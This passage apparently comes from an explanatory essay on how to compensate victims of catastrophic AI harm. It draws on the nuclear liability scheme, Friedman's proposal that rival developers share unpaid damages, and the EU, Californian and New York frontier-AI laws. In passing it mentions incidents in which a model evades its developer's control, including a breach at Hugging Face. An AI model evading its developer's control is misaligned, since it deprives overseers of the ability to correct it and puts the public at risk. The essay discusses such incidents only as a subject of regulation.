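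The two layers can provide about $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge. That is the limit of the industry's liability for an accident at one reactor, and Congress would have to decide whether to provide more. Critics call the limit a subsidy because companies do not have to insure against the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion.

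No American accident has used the second layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, cover was available by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Adjusters advanced families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not use, and some families returned money.

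*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes borrowing parts of the nuclear liability scheme for AI. The developer of a frontier model would be strictly liable for a "Critical AI Occurrence", so victims would not have to prove fault. Its liability would also be exclusive, which means victims could not sue its suppliers or customers. This would solve one many-hands problem by naming a single payer in advance, but rival developers would owe nothing. Total liability would be capped, as in the nuclear scheme. The paper argues that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so a higher limit combined with compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims than they can expect now.

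### Friedman's proposal for AI developers

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one developer caused a catastrophe and could not afford the damages, the other developers would have to cover the rest. Friedman models this on state guaranty associations, through which insurance companies pay the claims owed by a member that has failed. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, based on a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

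The scheme addresses what lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. A company cannot lose more than it has, so it has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. This matters only for very large disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers damages of about $20 billion and points out that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have hundreds of billions in net assets. But Friedman cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and AI might help someone release a worse virus.

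Suppose developer A causes $100 billion of damage but can pay only $40 billion. Developers B, C and D must then cover the other $60 billion in proportion to their risk scores (all the figures are invented).

| Developer | Risk score | Share of the excess | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not used | None | $40 billion |
| B | 3 | One half | $30 billion |
| C | 2 | One third | $20 billion |
| D | 1 | One sixth | $10 billion |

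Before the accident, A has a 1% chance each year of causing it. A safety measure would halve that chance but cost A $250 million a year. The measure would reduce the expected damage by $500 million a year, so it is worth having. But A would save only $200 million a year in expected damages payments, because it could never pay more than $40 billion. Under ordinary liability, a company that cared only about profit would reject the measure, leaving the public with the other $300 million a year of expected harm.

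Friedman's scheme would make A's rivals bear that $300 million, with B bearing $150 million, C $100 million and D $50 million. B would then gain by giving A the missing $50 million, or by sharing a safety tool that made the measure cheaper. The scheme could also affect the race itself, because B would have a financial reason to worry about A's carelessness and about any of its own decisions that led A to hurry.

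The strength of that reason would depend on what else is at stake. B's expected cost from A is 1% of $30 billion, or $300 million a year. A company that expected to gain hundreds of billions from winning the race might consider that a minor expense. Victims would also have to establish A's liability before anyone else paid, so the scheme would be weak if courts rarely held developers liable.

#### Moral hazard

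A might take more risks if it knew that its rivals would pay, which economists call moral hazard. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the rivals pay only after A has run out of money, so that A has no more protection than it has now. The remaining cost of its recklessness would then fall on companies that could put pressure on it, instead of on the public.

Friedman admits that letting A fail could be a mistake if it was close to an important safety discovery, or if less scrupulous companies might buy its assets. The other companies could instead start paying once damages reached a fixed sum, and treat the money as a loan that A had to repay. That would keep A in business but bring back some of the moral hazard. A company might also put its riskiest research into a subsidiary with few assets. Unless the scheme counted the parent company's money too, the subsidiary could run out of funds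 almost immediately and its rivals would have to pay the rest.

Another difficulty is that the payments could bankrupt B. C and D would then have to cover B's share as well as their own, and might fail in turn. A catastrophe could also reduce the value of every AI company just when they had to pay. The nuclear scheme limits this danger by capping each reactor's payments, but a similar cap for AI would again leave victims unpaid.

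#### Membership and the risk formula

Someone has to decide which companies belong to the scheme. If only companies with large revenues have to join, a small company with a dangerous model might stay outside, but if every small developer has to join, the possible payments might put new companies out of business. Existing members would also have a financial reason to keep out a risky newcomer, which could be good for safety but would protect them from competition. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* treats the membership rules as a further design question.

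The formula could also penalize safety work. Computing power is easy to measure, but developers use some of it for safety, so a crude formula would charge OpenAI more for the extra computing that its new monitoring requires. The nuclear pool largely avoids this problem because the owners pay equally for each large reactor. Equal shares would be simpler for AI too, but they would give a developer no reward for reducing its own risk. With risk-based shares, if C had cut its score from 2 to 1, it would owe $12 billion instead of $20 billion, and B and D would make up the difference.

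#### Foreign developers

An American court can collect from a foreign company that has property or business in the United States, but may collect nothing from a Chinese developer that has neither. If such a company caused the catastrophe, Congress would have to choose between making American developers pay for a rival they could not monitor and leaving the victims without a fund. American developers could also complain that the scheme raised their costs while foreign rivals paid nothing. Friedman mentions foreign competitors only as possible buyers of a failed developer's assets and staff.

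The nuclear industry offers a partial model for AI. Under an international convention that came into force in 2015, each member country runs its own compensation system, and all members contribute to an additional fund if one country's system can't cover the damage. An AI version would cover the companies that American developers most often cite as a reason to continue development only if China joined.

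### Paying for harm without being at fault

A pool can close a gap in liability, in van de Poel's sense, and leave open whether anyone deserves blame. If B, C and D paid $60 billion after A's catastrophe, that would not show that they had done anything wrong, since they might have urged A to slow down. Reactor owners would likewise have to pay for an accident at a plant they had never visited, and people would not blame them for it just because they paid.

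Strict liability has the same effect for a single developer. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), another model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm by treating their work as an ultra-hazardous activity, a category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives. A court could order a developer to pay without deciding whether it had been careless. Victims would avoid a long argument about what the company should have known, though they might still want to find out.

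Victims can also be compensated before anyone has settled who was at fault. Families near Three Mile Island received money within days, while the last lawsuit over the accident ended in 2003. It would be unfair to make victims of an AI disaster wait that long while lawyers argued over which executive was at fault. However, prompt payment may reduce the pressure for an inquiry, particularly if a company settles without admitting anything. A compensation law could avoid this by requiring an investigation even after victims have received their money.

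Bierczynski's case shows the difference on a smaller scale. After the crash, Rogers had Race arrested and charged with traffic offences, but not Bierczynski. The judges refused to let Bierczynski's lawyers tell the jury about this. Rogers may have thought Race was more to blame, but that did not affect whether Bierczynski had to pay.

Some harms are too large to compensate. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Weil, a legal scholar, calls certain harms "practically non-compensable" because nobody could sue or collect damages afterwards. Human extinction is the extreme example. Liability cannot deter a developer from causing a harm if it knows no court will ever award damages for it, so lawmakers who want to prevent such harms also need rules that apply beforehand.

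### Duties under European, Californian and New York law

Three laws impose such duties on the developers of the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 were in force at the start of December 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
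|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025 for general-purpose models | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Computing power used in training | Strictest duties normally start above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Deadline for reporting the gravest incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
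| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Free open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the EU presumes above the threshold in the table, must also test the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act allowed the European Commission to fine providers from August 2026 and gave providers until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

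SB 53 relies more on companies' own rules. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and send California summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. But it sets no minimum safety standard for the frameworks, so a company with a cautious framework has stricter obligations than one with a lax framework.

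New York's law is similar. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework. The law covers catastrophes that would kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion of property damage, including those in which a model evades its developer's control. A loss of control that causes death or bodily injury also counts as a critical safety incident, but a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, might not qualify on that ground. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the fines and notes that an Illinois law will follow in 2027.

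The fines in California and New York are small compared with the revenue of the companies they cover. The fines also go to the state, so a victim would still have to sue for compensation under ordinary liability law.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

Congress can pass laws that override state laws (pre-emption), but it had not done so for frontier AI by the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three attempts to override state AI laws in the previous year: an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement. The order, which President Trump signed in December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the President nor the Commission has the authority to override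 state laws without Congress.

The main bill in Congress has become less restrictive of state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on an early version in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California and New York laws. In November, Trahan called for a federal minimum instead, which would let more protective state laws stand. The bill would also preserve generally applicable law, which probably includes ordinary negligence claims.

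### Whether any of these duties cover the race

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the state laws in California, New York and Illinois as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Each of these requirements applies to one company at a time, so a developer could obey all three laws and still race. Suppose developer A thoroughly tests a model and releases it six months earlier than planned, and developer B hurriedly cuts its own tests in response. A has published its framework, assessed its model and reported its incidents, and none of the laws expressly requires it to consider how its release date will affect B. Regulators might be able to fine B, but only for B's own failures.

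The laws may still slow the race indirectly. Askell and colleagues list market forces, regulation and liability among the usual incentives for companies to make safe products. If every developer must run the same test, none can gain time by skipping it, so there is less incentive to race while others are careful. A company cannot meet the European duty to reduce systemic risks just by describing what it does, so that duty can have this effect more directly than a duty to publish a policy.

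Incident reports could also help officials notice a danger that no single company can see. Officials would have reports from several companies, whereas the ten testing teams in the earlier example did not share their results. California must publish anonymous summaries of its reports every year from 2027. But knowing that several companies' models are failing in the same way does not give a state official the power to make them all wait.

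The European Commission comes closest to having that power. Under the AI Act, it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. If it found that several leading models posed the same serious risk, it could in principle act against all of them at once. But it would have to justify each decision by the risks of the model concerned, and a company barred from selling a model in Europe could still train its successor in the United States.
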